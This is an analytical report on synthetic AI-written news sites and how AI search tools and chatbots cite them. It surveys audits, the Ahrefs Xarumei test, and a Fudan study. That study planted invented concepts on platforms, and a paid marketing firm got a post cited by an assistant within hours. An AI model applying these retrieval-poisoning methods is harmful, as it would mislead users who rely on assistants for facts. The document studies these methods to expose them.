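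A site is also more likely to be cited if it answers the question directly. PPC Land describes a test from December 2025 in which the search-software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and planted conflicting stories about it. Ahrefs then put 56 questions to eight AI tools. Almost all of them used the planted stories, even though an official FAQ denied them. Ahrefs concluded that AI tools favor the most detailed story, even if it's false. A critic in Search Engine Journal objected that the tools were not choosing between truth and lies. That is right, since Xarumei did not exist and its official page was as fictional as the rest. The test still suggests that AI tools can favor a page that gives specifics over one that only denies them.

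A synthetic newsroom can generate a page for every likely wording of a question at almost no cost. Google says this is unnecessary because its systems recognize synonyms, and that creating such pages mainly to manipulate AI answers breaks its rule on scaled content abuse. Matching a question's exact wording may therefore help a page less in Google than in other assistants.

Recent dates probably help too. Both of OpenAI's sample queries about cancer drugs include the year, and Google says retrieval makes its answers fresher. A site that publishes every day always has recent pages. But none of these tests changed only a page's date, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

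### Blocked crawlers

Many reputable publishers also disallow AI crawlers on their sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets. The study checked each site's robots.txt file for rules on 63 AI crawlers.

| Sites with a robots.txt file, 2025 | Reputable news | Misinformation |
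|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler completely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

Twenty-three percent of reputable sites barred at least one crawler in September 2023, compared with 4.6 percent of misinformation sites. Publishers seem to follow news about crawlers closely. In July 2024, after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt files, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access barred it completely.

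These figures relate more directly to training than to citations. Reputable sites most often blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. A different crawler, OAI-SearchBot, determines whether ChatGPT's search answers can summarise a site, so a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can still appear in those answers. However, about 45 percent of the reputable sites also blocked ChatGPT-User. If Search Engine Land is right about how ChatGPT opens pages, this prevents ChatGPT from reading those sites' articles when users ask about them.

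Google's AI Overviews use the ordinary search index, so blocking other companies' crawlers has no effect on them. Until at least April 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of them had to use controls that also affected its normal search results. Google now offers separate controls.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and some sites block them outright. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and his co-authors requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites appeared to block the requests. For a second Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Misinformation sites are therefore less open in practice than their robots.txt files suggest. The researchers did not test what assistants cite, and many synthetic newsrooms are not on any list of misinformation sites.

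If a newspaper blocks an AI assistant from its page, a site that has reworded the story may be the only version the assistant can read, which can lead it to cite the copy instead of the original. A Columbia University study covered by Fortune (2025) found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

Some operators also try to attract AI systems. Acutus, for example, had an llms.txt file, which describes the site for language models. Google says that Search, including its AI features, doesn't use these files, although it may index one like any other page. OpenAI's advice to publishers covers OAI-SearchBot and a tag for keeping pages out of results, but doesn't mention llms.txt. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the files in other assistants, so there is no good evidence that they have any effect.

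### A local question with three candidate pages

Suppose someone in a small town asks an assistant, "Why is the Mill Street bridge closed, and when will it reopen?" The assistant's search returns three pages. The first is a report from last week in the local newspaper, headlined "Council hears from engineers", which says that inspectors had found cracks. The second is a closure notice that the county posted a month ago, which gives the bridge's official number. The third is "Why Is the Mill Street Bridge Closed? Reopening Date Explained", which a synthetic newsroom published this morning. It is a rewrite of the newspaper's report with an invented reopening date in March.

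In this hypothetical example, the assistant scores each page from 0 to 1 on three qualities and adds up the weighted scores. No company publishes such weights, and every number here is made up.

| Page | Fit with the question | Recency | Publisher's standing | Total, weights 60/20/20 | Total, weights 40/10/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| County notice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
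| Synthetic newsroom | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The synthetic newsroom ranks first when most of the weight is on fit, and last when half of the weight is on standing. But standing is a poor substitute for accountability, because an operator can buy it. If this operator had bought an old local title with a standing of 0.8, the page would score 0.86 with the second set of weights and rank first again.

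An assistant that ranks the newspaper first can still cite the invented date. It may search separately for "Mill Street bridge reopening date", and only the page with the invented date answers that query. The newspaper didn't give a date because the engineers hadn't set one. To get this right, the assistant would have to doubt the date because two better sources, the newspaper and the county notice, don't give one. If the newspaper also blocks the assistant's crawler, the lack of a date in the county notice is the only reason left for doubt.

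### The experiment with a made-up concept

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested ten AI search tools, six of them Chinese. Southern (2026) reported on 19 October, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that four English-language tools had cited a concept the researchers invented, while the researchers' other topics mostly failed.

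In March 2026 the researchers put the same questions to all ten tools and recorded 17,211 citations to see which websites each tool cited most. Many were platforms where anyone can post. In April the researchers wrote articles on three topics with ChatGPT's help, edited them by hand and posted articles on each topic to nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. The articles had question-and-answer sections, and used statistics and quotations to seem authoritative. Each also contained made-up phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. Before publishing, they checked that these details did not already appear in the tools' answers.

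| Topic | Tools that cited a post within seven days | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages make the method look more effective than it was, because they cover only tools that cited a post, from the first day they did so. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one. Grok, Google's AI search, Perplexity and ChatGPT all cited a post about the concept. Of those four, only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and none cited a post about the product.

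The opinion articles competed with existing writing on the subject, so their weaker result fits the idea of a data void. The product's result is harder to explain, since the product was as new as the concept. The questions about it were requests for comparisons and buying advice, which may have led the tools to pages about real products. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They also tried ten more invented topics, with one post on each of three platforms, and nine of the ten got at least one citation or repeated detail. "Mostly failed" therefore applies to the two other topics in the main test, but not to invented subjects in general.

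The researchers compared matched articles on favoured and unfavoured platforms, and the article on the favoured platform was noticed first in all five comparisons. The result most relevant to synthetic newsrooms is that a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. A newsroom on a new domain starts from much the same position, but it has more than a week to get cited, and LLMrefs did get a page on a personal website cited for a word that nobody else used. An operator could also avoid the wait by buying an established title or posting the stories on a platform that assistants already favour.

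Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the firm had placed 13 posts, and within another hour the assistant Doubao had cited one. This was a single purchase, but the trade in such promotion extends beyond one firm. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of 3,755 accounts whose articles reach the answers of Chinese assistants.

The concept took longer to remove from assistants' answers than to get into them. The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the concept when they stopped checking four days later. A newsroom that withdrew a false story could not count on assistants to drop it the same day.

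The experiment covered few topics and ran only once, in spring 2026, and the tools change often. Its subjects were invented, which made the citations easy to trace and avoided misleading anyone, but few people would ever ask about such subjects. On a local question like the one about the bridge, a synthetic site usually competes with at least some honest sources.

### How AI Overviews use and choose their sources

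An AI answer may not reflect the source it cites, even if the source is good. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

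The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. The true rate is probably lower because the researchers did not read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the summary and the check.

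The remaining 89 percent of claims matched a source, but the source itself could be wrong. If an AI Overview accurately repeated the invented reopening date for the bridge, this method would count the claim as supported.

Xu and colleagues also compared the cited sites with the first page of ordinary results for the same search, and found that 29.8 percent of the cited domains did not appear there. They infer that AI Overviews select sources by a different mechanism from Google's ranking. Query fan-out is another possible explanation, because a page that ranks low for the user's own words may rank high for one of the related queries. Either way, someone who checks only the first page of results will miss some of the summary's sources.

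These extra sources scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear on the first page, averaging 0.757 against 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the cited sites together averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results. Much of that gap comes from social media links further down the page, and the top three results were slightly more credible than the AI Overviews' sources.

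This is reassuring about well-known sites, but it is weak evidence about synthetic newsrooms. The scale covers 11,520 domains, and about 40 percent of the citations had no score. Most of those went to social platforms and company sites, but a news site launched last month would also be unscored. More than half of the roughly 7,500 websites that AI Overviews cited appeared only once in the 40 days, so a small newsroom could be among them without changing any average. The searches were also mostly about sports and entertainment, where an obscure local site has plenty of competition.

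## How often assistants cite them

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often assistants cite synthetic newsrooms. Existing audits measure related things. One counts cited pages that AI probably wrote, regardless of who published them. Two count answers that cite political sites posing as local news, whether or not AI wrote the articles. Others test whether assistants repeat false stories, which they can do without citing anything.

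### AI-written pages among the citations

For the largest audit, published in May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Real users had typed the questions into other AI tools. The 257 on health and 175 on politics came from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations from spring 2025. The 280 on the environment came from a climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France. The researchers kept only English questions relevant to the United States. A program then entered each one on the assistants' own websites, because answers from the developer interfaces can differ from what users see.

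The assistants gave 2,848 answers, of which 8.8 percent cited nothing. The others cited 26,266 different web addresses. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of these pages, or 73 percent. The rest included PDFs, images, videos and pages that had disappeared. Pangram, the AI-text detector, rated 2,916 of the texts "highly likely" and another 140 "likely" to be AI-written, together 16 percent of the texts extracted. That figure excludes 283 pages that Pangram rated only "possibly" AI-written.

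| Assistant | Cited pages judged AI-written | Share of its cited pages | Average citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% | 8.4 |
| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% | 7.3 |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% | 7.9 |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% | 14.7 |

These shares can't be compared directly with the 16 percent, which covers only pages that Pangram analysed. ChatGPT's 7.3 percent is probably too low because it is a share of everything ChatGPT cited, including pages whose text nobody checked. The other three shares don't quite match the totals elsewhere in the paper, which would give 26.9 percent for Copilot, 15.1 for Gemini and 8.4 for Perplexity. The order is the same either way, with Copilot far ahead.

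The paper is also inconsistent about topics. Allaham and Diakopoulos write in their introduction that answers about the environment had the highest proportion of AI-written sources. In their results, health had the highest, at 16.3 percent, followed by the environment at 13.3 and politics at 11.1. The assistants cited more sources on the environment, so it had the largest number of AI-written pages, 1,633 against 1,408 for health, which may explain the mistake. When discussing the study's limits, they also round the main finding of 16 percent up to "approximately one in five", although it is less than one in six.

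### What the detector missed

The 16 percent figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human-written texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they had generated with recent chatbots. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly.

Those texts were easy to classify because each came either entirely from a person or straight from a chatbot. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 105 recent articles, 15 from each of seven websites that journalists and other experts had identified as AI-generated. Pangram failed to classify 33 of them (31.4 percent) as AI-written, and GPTZero missed 32.

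Suppose Pangram missed the same proportion of the pages that the assistants cited, and never mistook human work for AI. It would then have caught only 68.6 percent of the AI-written pages, and their true share would be

0.16 / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 percent.

This correction assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which Allaham and Diakopoulos call reasonable but could not confirm. The detectors disagreed about 19 articles and, given the totals, must both have classified the same 23 as human. Both had just recognised all 200 chatbot texts, so they seem unlikely to have both missed 23 AI articles unless somebody had heavily rewritten them. People may have written some of the 23. If people wrote all of them, Pangram missed only 10 of the other 82, and the corrected share falls to about 18 percent.

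A difference in method could raise the figure instead. In the test on the 105 articles, the researchers counted 14 with a "mixed" verdict as AI-written, but in the audit they discarded every page rated "possibly" AI-written. If they had discarded all 14, the miss rate would have been 45 percent and the corrected share 29 percent. The test articles also came from news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, while many of the cited pages explained health or climate questions, on which Pangram may be more or less accurate.

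Human work wrongly flagged as AI-generated is a smaller concern. The detectors' developers report an error rate of about one in 10,000, at which Pangram would have wrongly flagged about two of the 19,154 pages. The researchers therefore treat 16 percent as a minimum, which seems right for the pages they could read.

### Which sites the AI-written pages came from

Most of the AI-written pages in this audit probably didn't come from synthetic newsrooms. The 35 sites with the most flagged pages account for a quarter of all flagged pages, and many of them are narrow explainer sites on health or the environment. For example, Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. It also flagged all 28 from factually.co, which describes itself on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool".

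Well-known sites are on the list too. Pangram flagged 61 of 520 Reddit pages, 35 of 78 pages from The Times of India, and 44 of 1,078 from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research. A scientist who has a chatbot polish a paper is still responsible for it, and a newspaper's editors can still correct an article that AI drafted. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated, mostly without disclosure.

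The remaining three quarters of the flagged pages are spread across many sites. Pangram flagged at least one page on 1,754 sites, and exactly one on two thirds of them. Some of these sites may well be synthetic newsrooms, but Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check who publishes them or whether their authors exist. Checking the mastheads of a few hundred of the sites, chosen at random, could give a first estimate of how many are synthetic newsrooms. They did look for AI disclosures on 200 flagged pages and found none, though a site may disclose its use of AI elsewhere.

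The questions were also general, such as who the US ambassador to Israel is or whether two medicines can be taken together, and few would lead an assistant to a small-town news site.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

Elections produce more suitable questions, because voters may ask about candidates whom few outlets cover. On 30 October 2026, Huo reported NPR's test of such a case, which involved the anonymous network that VisionHeight had identified, including its sites that promote Democratic House candidates. ChatGPT cited sites posing as local news in about half of its responses (19), while Google's products avoided promoting them.

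If 19 responses were about half the total, NPR had roughly 38 responses from ChatGPT. With a sample that small, the rate for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The result still shows that sites with no known owner can get into ChatGPT's answers about a real election.

People may have written the stories, as with other pink slime sites, so the 19 responses don't measure how often ChatGPT cites AI-written text.

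NewsGuard ran a larger test of the same kind, which its analysts described in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site. Only one answer called a cited site partisan.

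The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 24 for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Claude differs from Copilot and Perplexity by only one answer, so the order in the middle of the table means very little. The ten-answer gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance.

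Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, 80 did not say it was partisan. This lack of warning is the most solid finding because it hardly varied. Readers can't easily tell from a site's name that it is partisan. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet unrelated to the Alaska Independent despite the similar name, reported in August who was behind both sites.

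Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. This is weak evidence that the chatbots favour one side, because NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so there were more of their articles to find. A fairer comparison would divide each side's citations by its number of relevant articles.

The analysts drew a stronger conclusion than their count supports. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them as writing that voters are being served "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The magazine's own summary, reproduced in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), describes the sites as "shaping" the chatbots' responses. But the percentages would count an answer that cites a partisan site for the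 date of a debate the same as one that repeats an attack on a candidate. The best support for the stronger claim is that in 7.7 percent of answers (13 of them), a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

NewsGuard picked the sites because they were partisan and looked like local news. As in NPR's test, AI authorship was not the criterion, so the 48.2 percent can't be used as a rate for AI-written sources. It also isn't a rate for election questions in general, because the prompts involved sites NewsGuard had already chosen. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 13 percent of US adults said they used chatbots to get news, but nobody knows how many of them ask questions like these.

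NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells source ratings, and since May 2026 its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has displayed them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. A finding that chatbots fail to warn people about their sources helps promote the extension. This is no reason to think that NewsGuard miscounted, since anyone with the saved answers could repeat the count. But NewsGuard had more discretion in choosing the sites and prompts, and nobody outside the company has repeated the audit.

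### A better result on foreign propaganda

NewsGuard was also a partner in the test most favourable to the chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes how the two organisations took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July.

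On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with the correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, discussed the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

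Some of the remaining answers were muddled rather than plainly wrong. Meta AI told NewsGuard that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Le Point had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

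NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on at most 14 answers.

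Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context. The first objection is a good reason not to read the results as error rates for everyday searches. But rare questions are still worth testing, because a weak page has little competition on them.

The citations in this experiment are harder to interpret than the answers. The chatbots and summaries mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. But a chatbot may cite such a site while casting doubt on it, which a simple citation count would record as a failure. For example, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

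Claude's failures contained more state-aligned sources than its successes. The sources may have misled it, or it may have failed on the stories with the fewest reliable articles available. NPR identified these sources by matching them against existing lists of state outlets and Russia-affiliated sites, so it would have missed a new imitation of a local paper that was not yet on any list. The test did not establish whether AI had written any of the sites, although NPR notes that propagandists have used AI to increase the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site.

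### Earlier tests of false stories

NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on Russian disinformation two years earlier, in June 2024. It gave them prompts based on false stories from John Mark Dougan's network of 167 sites that posed as local news outlets, and they repeated the stories in 32 percent of their answers. According to Axios, The New York Times had already covered the network on its front page the month before.

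The two results are closer than the coverage suggests. In 2026, about a quarter of the answers fell short of a debunk, but that includes muddled answers, which NPR counted as failures. The chatbots may have improved a good deal or only a little. The published figures don't show which, because the stories, prompts and scoring all changed.

NewsGuard's regular monitoring doesn't show steady progress either. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ten leading chatbots gave false claims in reply to news prompts 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. None of these figures counts citations, and the rate of false claims can rise simply because chatbots answer questions they used to decline.

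### How the assistants differ in their sources

Suzgun and colleagues started from reliable stories, unlike the audits so far, which start from a suspect page or story. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's articles from six regional BBC News services into 150 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,100. They put the questions to six chatbot models with web search enabled. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly. In a separate one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the models had to answer without a list of options.

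Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, yet Claude got 90.4 percent of the questions right. The BBC bars many AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over copying, so compliance with its rules may explain why some models rarely or never cited it. Those models found the same facts on other sites. This works well for stories the BBC has covered, because many reputable outlets cover them too. When only one local paper has reported a story, the other sources may be rewrites like those on Prism's Grand Traverse site.

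The models' errors usually came from their sources rather than their reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 errors with the help of three language models. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7 percent, it had answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. The first kind of error clustered around very local details and names that few outlets mention. A chatbot that can't find the original report of a local event may therefore answer from a synthetic newsroom's version.

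The study does not show that this happens often. Suzgun and colleagues did not check whether any cited site was AI-written or had invented staff. They also point out that the BBC is easy to find on the web, so less prominent outlets would probably give worse results.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What counted | Result | Did the test establish that AI wrote the sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
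| Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026 | A cited page that Pangram judged AI-written | 16% of analysed pages | Yes, for individual pages, subject to detector errors |
| Huo, October 2026 | A ChatGPT response citing a site that poses as local news | 19 responses, about half | No |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | An answer citing a partisan site that looks like local news | 48.2% of answers | No |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | An answer that did not debunk a false story | About 25% of answers | No |
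| NewsGuard, June 2024 | An answer repeating a false story | 32% of answers | No |

ChatGPT had the lowest rate of the four assistants in the first test and the highest of seven in NewsGuard's election audit. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Allaham and Diakopoulos report a share of citations, while NewsGuard reports the share of answers with at least one citation of the wrong kind. An assistant that gives more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If a share s of its citations is AI-written and it gives n citations per answer, the proportion of answers with at least one AI-written source is

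1 − (1 − s)^n

provided that such sources are spread evenly over the answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 14.7 citations, of which 7.3 percent were AI-written, so about 67 percent of its answers would contain at least one. Gemini gave half as many citations with twice the rate and comes out at 68 percent. Perplexity's figure is 54 percent and Copilot's 94. The real proportions are probably lower, since AI-written pages are likely to cluster on certain questions, but ChatGPT's apparent advantage over Gemini disappears.

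The audits' definitions matter even more. NewsGuard's audit counts partisan sites staffed by human writers but not medical papers polished by a chatbot, while Allaham and Diakopoulos's does the reverse. Every test of election answers or propaganda would miss a synthetic newsroom that covers local weddings for advertising money. The quickest way to connect the two kinds of audit would be to run the pages that chatbots cited in NewsGuard's 81 answers through an AI-text detector and check whether their authors exist.

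The type of question probably explains why chatbots handled foreign propaganda so much better than partisan local sites. NewsGuard had fact-checked each of the 15 false stories, and other outlets had covered many of the events behind them, so chatbots could usually find a reliable source. There may be no reliable coverage to compete with a new site about one House candidate, and nobody writes a fact-check of an article that is merely one-sided. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, reached a similar conclusion about Russian sites. It found little evidence that Russia was successfully "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web, and attributed some of the references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in credible information. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate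 information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

Suzgun and colleagues' results on false premises also fit. They slightly changed the facts in questions about real news so that each question assumed something untrue. Models that had answered 88 to 96 percent of the normal questions correctly answered only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones correctly, and the weakest model accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Half of NPR's questions also contained a false premise, but those premises were already circulating as propaganda, and people had published rebuttals. Suzgun and colleagues had only just invented theirs, so no article had refuted them.

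Products also differ, though the audits agree only in part. In one audit, Microsoft's Copilot cited by far the largest share of AI-written pages, and in another, Bing's summaries were the worst at debunking propaganda. In NewsGuard's election audit, however, Copilot was close to the average. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers are grounded in search results, so weaknesses in Bing's results could affect both products, but nobody has tested this.

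Google's products avoided promoting VisionHeight's sites, but Gemini cited partisan sites in response to 10 of NewsGuard's 24 election prompts. The sites in NewsGuard's audit included networks that publish a great deal, whereas one of VisionHeight's, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories. Google's ranking may exclude a tiny new site but admit a busy network that is no more open about its backers. Google could also have acted against VisionHeight's sites specifically.

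Repeating the same audits would not easily show whether assistants are getting better, because companies correct the answers that testers show them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed on, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. A later test would need new questions of the same difficulty to distinguish general improvement from fixes to individual answers.

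## What happens when their stories are believed and repeated

People who doubt a story often look for a second source. A second source that has only repeated the first adds no evidence, but readers may not be able to tell whether it checked the facts for itself.

Suppose a reader gives a surprising story a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of one to four. Suppose also that a news outlet is three times as likely to run such a story if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to three to four, or 43 percent. An independent second report raises them to nine to four, or 69 percent. If the second report copies the first, the chance should stay at 43 percent, but a reader who takes it for independent confirmation will raise it to 69 percent.

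The first report can be an honest mistake. Dan Kennedy, who writes about the media, describes how human error led Mid Hudson News in Newburgh, New York, to publish a story about violence that had not happened. The aggregation site NewsBreak picked up the story and added an AI-written commentary lamenting social media's role in such violence.

Assistants shorten this loop because people use them to check claims. An assistant rewords the page it finds, so its answer can look like separate confirmation. In Huo's test for NPR, ChatGPT drew on anonymous sites posing as local news. A voter who read a story on one of those sites and then asked ChatGPT about it might have got the site's own claims back.

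### A fictional company in Google's answers

The best-documented example of the loop began with a company website rather than a news outlet. In July 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described its reporting on John Calce, the chief executive of a Texas refinery startup. After weeks of research, its reporters believed Calce was struggling to fund a single project. Shortly before publication, they checked another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a global oil storage business with more than 850 employees and six hubs. The reporter who wrote the account felt "a brief flash of panic" at the thought of having missed it.

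Google's AI Overview also described the company as a real business. The reporter then searched for an award the company had supposedly won, using the names of the award and the magazine behind it but not the company's name. The AI Overview listed Brownsville among the "recent notable recipients". This looked like outside confirmation, but Google had probably taken the claim from the company's own website.

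Other checks exposed the site. The reporters found no trace of its executives, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. None of its Texas phone numbers worked, and they were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code still contained a message inviting its maker to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The domain led to Hostinger, which offers an AI website builder for $2.99 a month and promises that customers will automatically appear in Google and AI search.

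The reporters quickly doubted the site because it contradicted what they already knew about Calce. A job applicant or a small supplier would have had no such research to compare it with. The site took up one paragraph of ProPublica's investigation.

Google replied that there might be no high-quality information about "uncommon search terms like these". That describes a data void, which is a fair explanation of why the system failed but doesn't explain why the AI Overview presented claims with so little support as fact. Hostinger suspended the site after ProPublica's inquiry. A lawyer for Calce's refinery company had written to Hostinger on 24 June to deny any connection with the site and demand that it stop using the company's address. Nobody has established who built the site or why.

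### The Editorial and the 47 newspapers

On 25 June 2026, a site called The Editorial published "The Ghost Paper That Ate Alabama" under the byline Elena Marchetti. The article said a media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced their reporters with AI, and closed the papers when readers and advertisers left.

None of this had happened. Tom Arenberg, who teaches news media at the University of Alabama, writes in his BirminghamWatch commentary *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) that several people sent him the article and many more shared it on social media. Two days after the article appeared, The Shelby County Reporter, one of the supposedly dead papers, won a state press award for the twentieth year in a row.

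Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and media and sits on the board of a group that supports new local newsrooms, was among those who believed the story. In *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, he retold it and quoted a passage about a retired teacher who printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers in a town of 1,800 people and lost money on every issue. Such exact, modest numbers usually come from a reporter who has spoken to someone, but a language model can produce them just as easily. The story also supported what many people in journalism already thought about replacing reporters with AI.

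After someone warned him, Werdmuller put a correction at the top of his post and left the original text below it. Anyone who opens the page will see the correction, but the headline still presents the closures as fact. A search engine or assistant that uses only the headline or a later passage could therefore treat the post as a second source for the story.

The Editorial removed the article within days, citing "fabricated specifics not supported by sources" in an editor's note. By 9 July the whole site had disappeared.

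In a Nieman Lab article that Werdmuller quotes, Joshua Benton treats AI-generated spam as familiar by now, but he is baffled by the choice of subject and wonders who would gain from a made-up story about weekly newspapers in Alabama.

Werdmuller writes in *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* that most of the site's articles concerned Taiwan or African countries where China is gaining influence, and that they took a China-friendly line. He suspects that the operator wanted language models to absorb these articles and repeat their claims. In his theory, the stories about journalism were bait, since journalists like to share news about their own industry and their links would make the site look trustworthy.

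The evidence for this is the mix of subjects and the fact that the bait worked on at least one writer. Both fit other explanations. Propaganda can be meant for human readers, and links from respected sites also help an operator who wants search traffic or hopes to sell the domain. Werdmuller found that the owner appeared to be a Finn with a one-person business. He offers no evidence that the owner was connected to the Chinese government or that any model repeated the site's claims. He admits he may be wrong and suggests the owner might have been running an experiment.

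### People and organisations named in false stories

In February 2026, Surrey Speak, a site in a city neighbouring Vancouver, reported that William Azaroff had resigned as executive director of the Vancouver party OneCity over old tweets on subjects including race and Indigenous identity. Azaroff had just become the party's candidate for mayor. He had never been its executive director, and he said he had written nothing like the tweets described. *Inside a Surrey 'Local News' Site Run by AI* (Vescera, 2026), an investigation for Canada's Investigative Journalism Foundation, found that the site's content appeared to be largely AI-generated and that none of its writers appeared to be real.

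Azaroff's team wondered whether a political opponent was responsible, but he thought an opponent would have got the basic facts right. Dimitris Dimitriadis of NewsGuard suspects that the software detected that Azaroff's nomination was trending and generated a story about it, in which case no person decided to accuse the candidate of misconduct.

Surrey Speak deleted the story after ten days without publishing a retraction to alert people who had already read it. The site had more than 10,000 Facebook followers, but Vescera does not say how many people read the article, and there is no evidence that Azaroff lost votes because of it.

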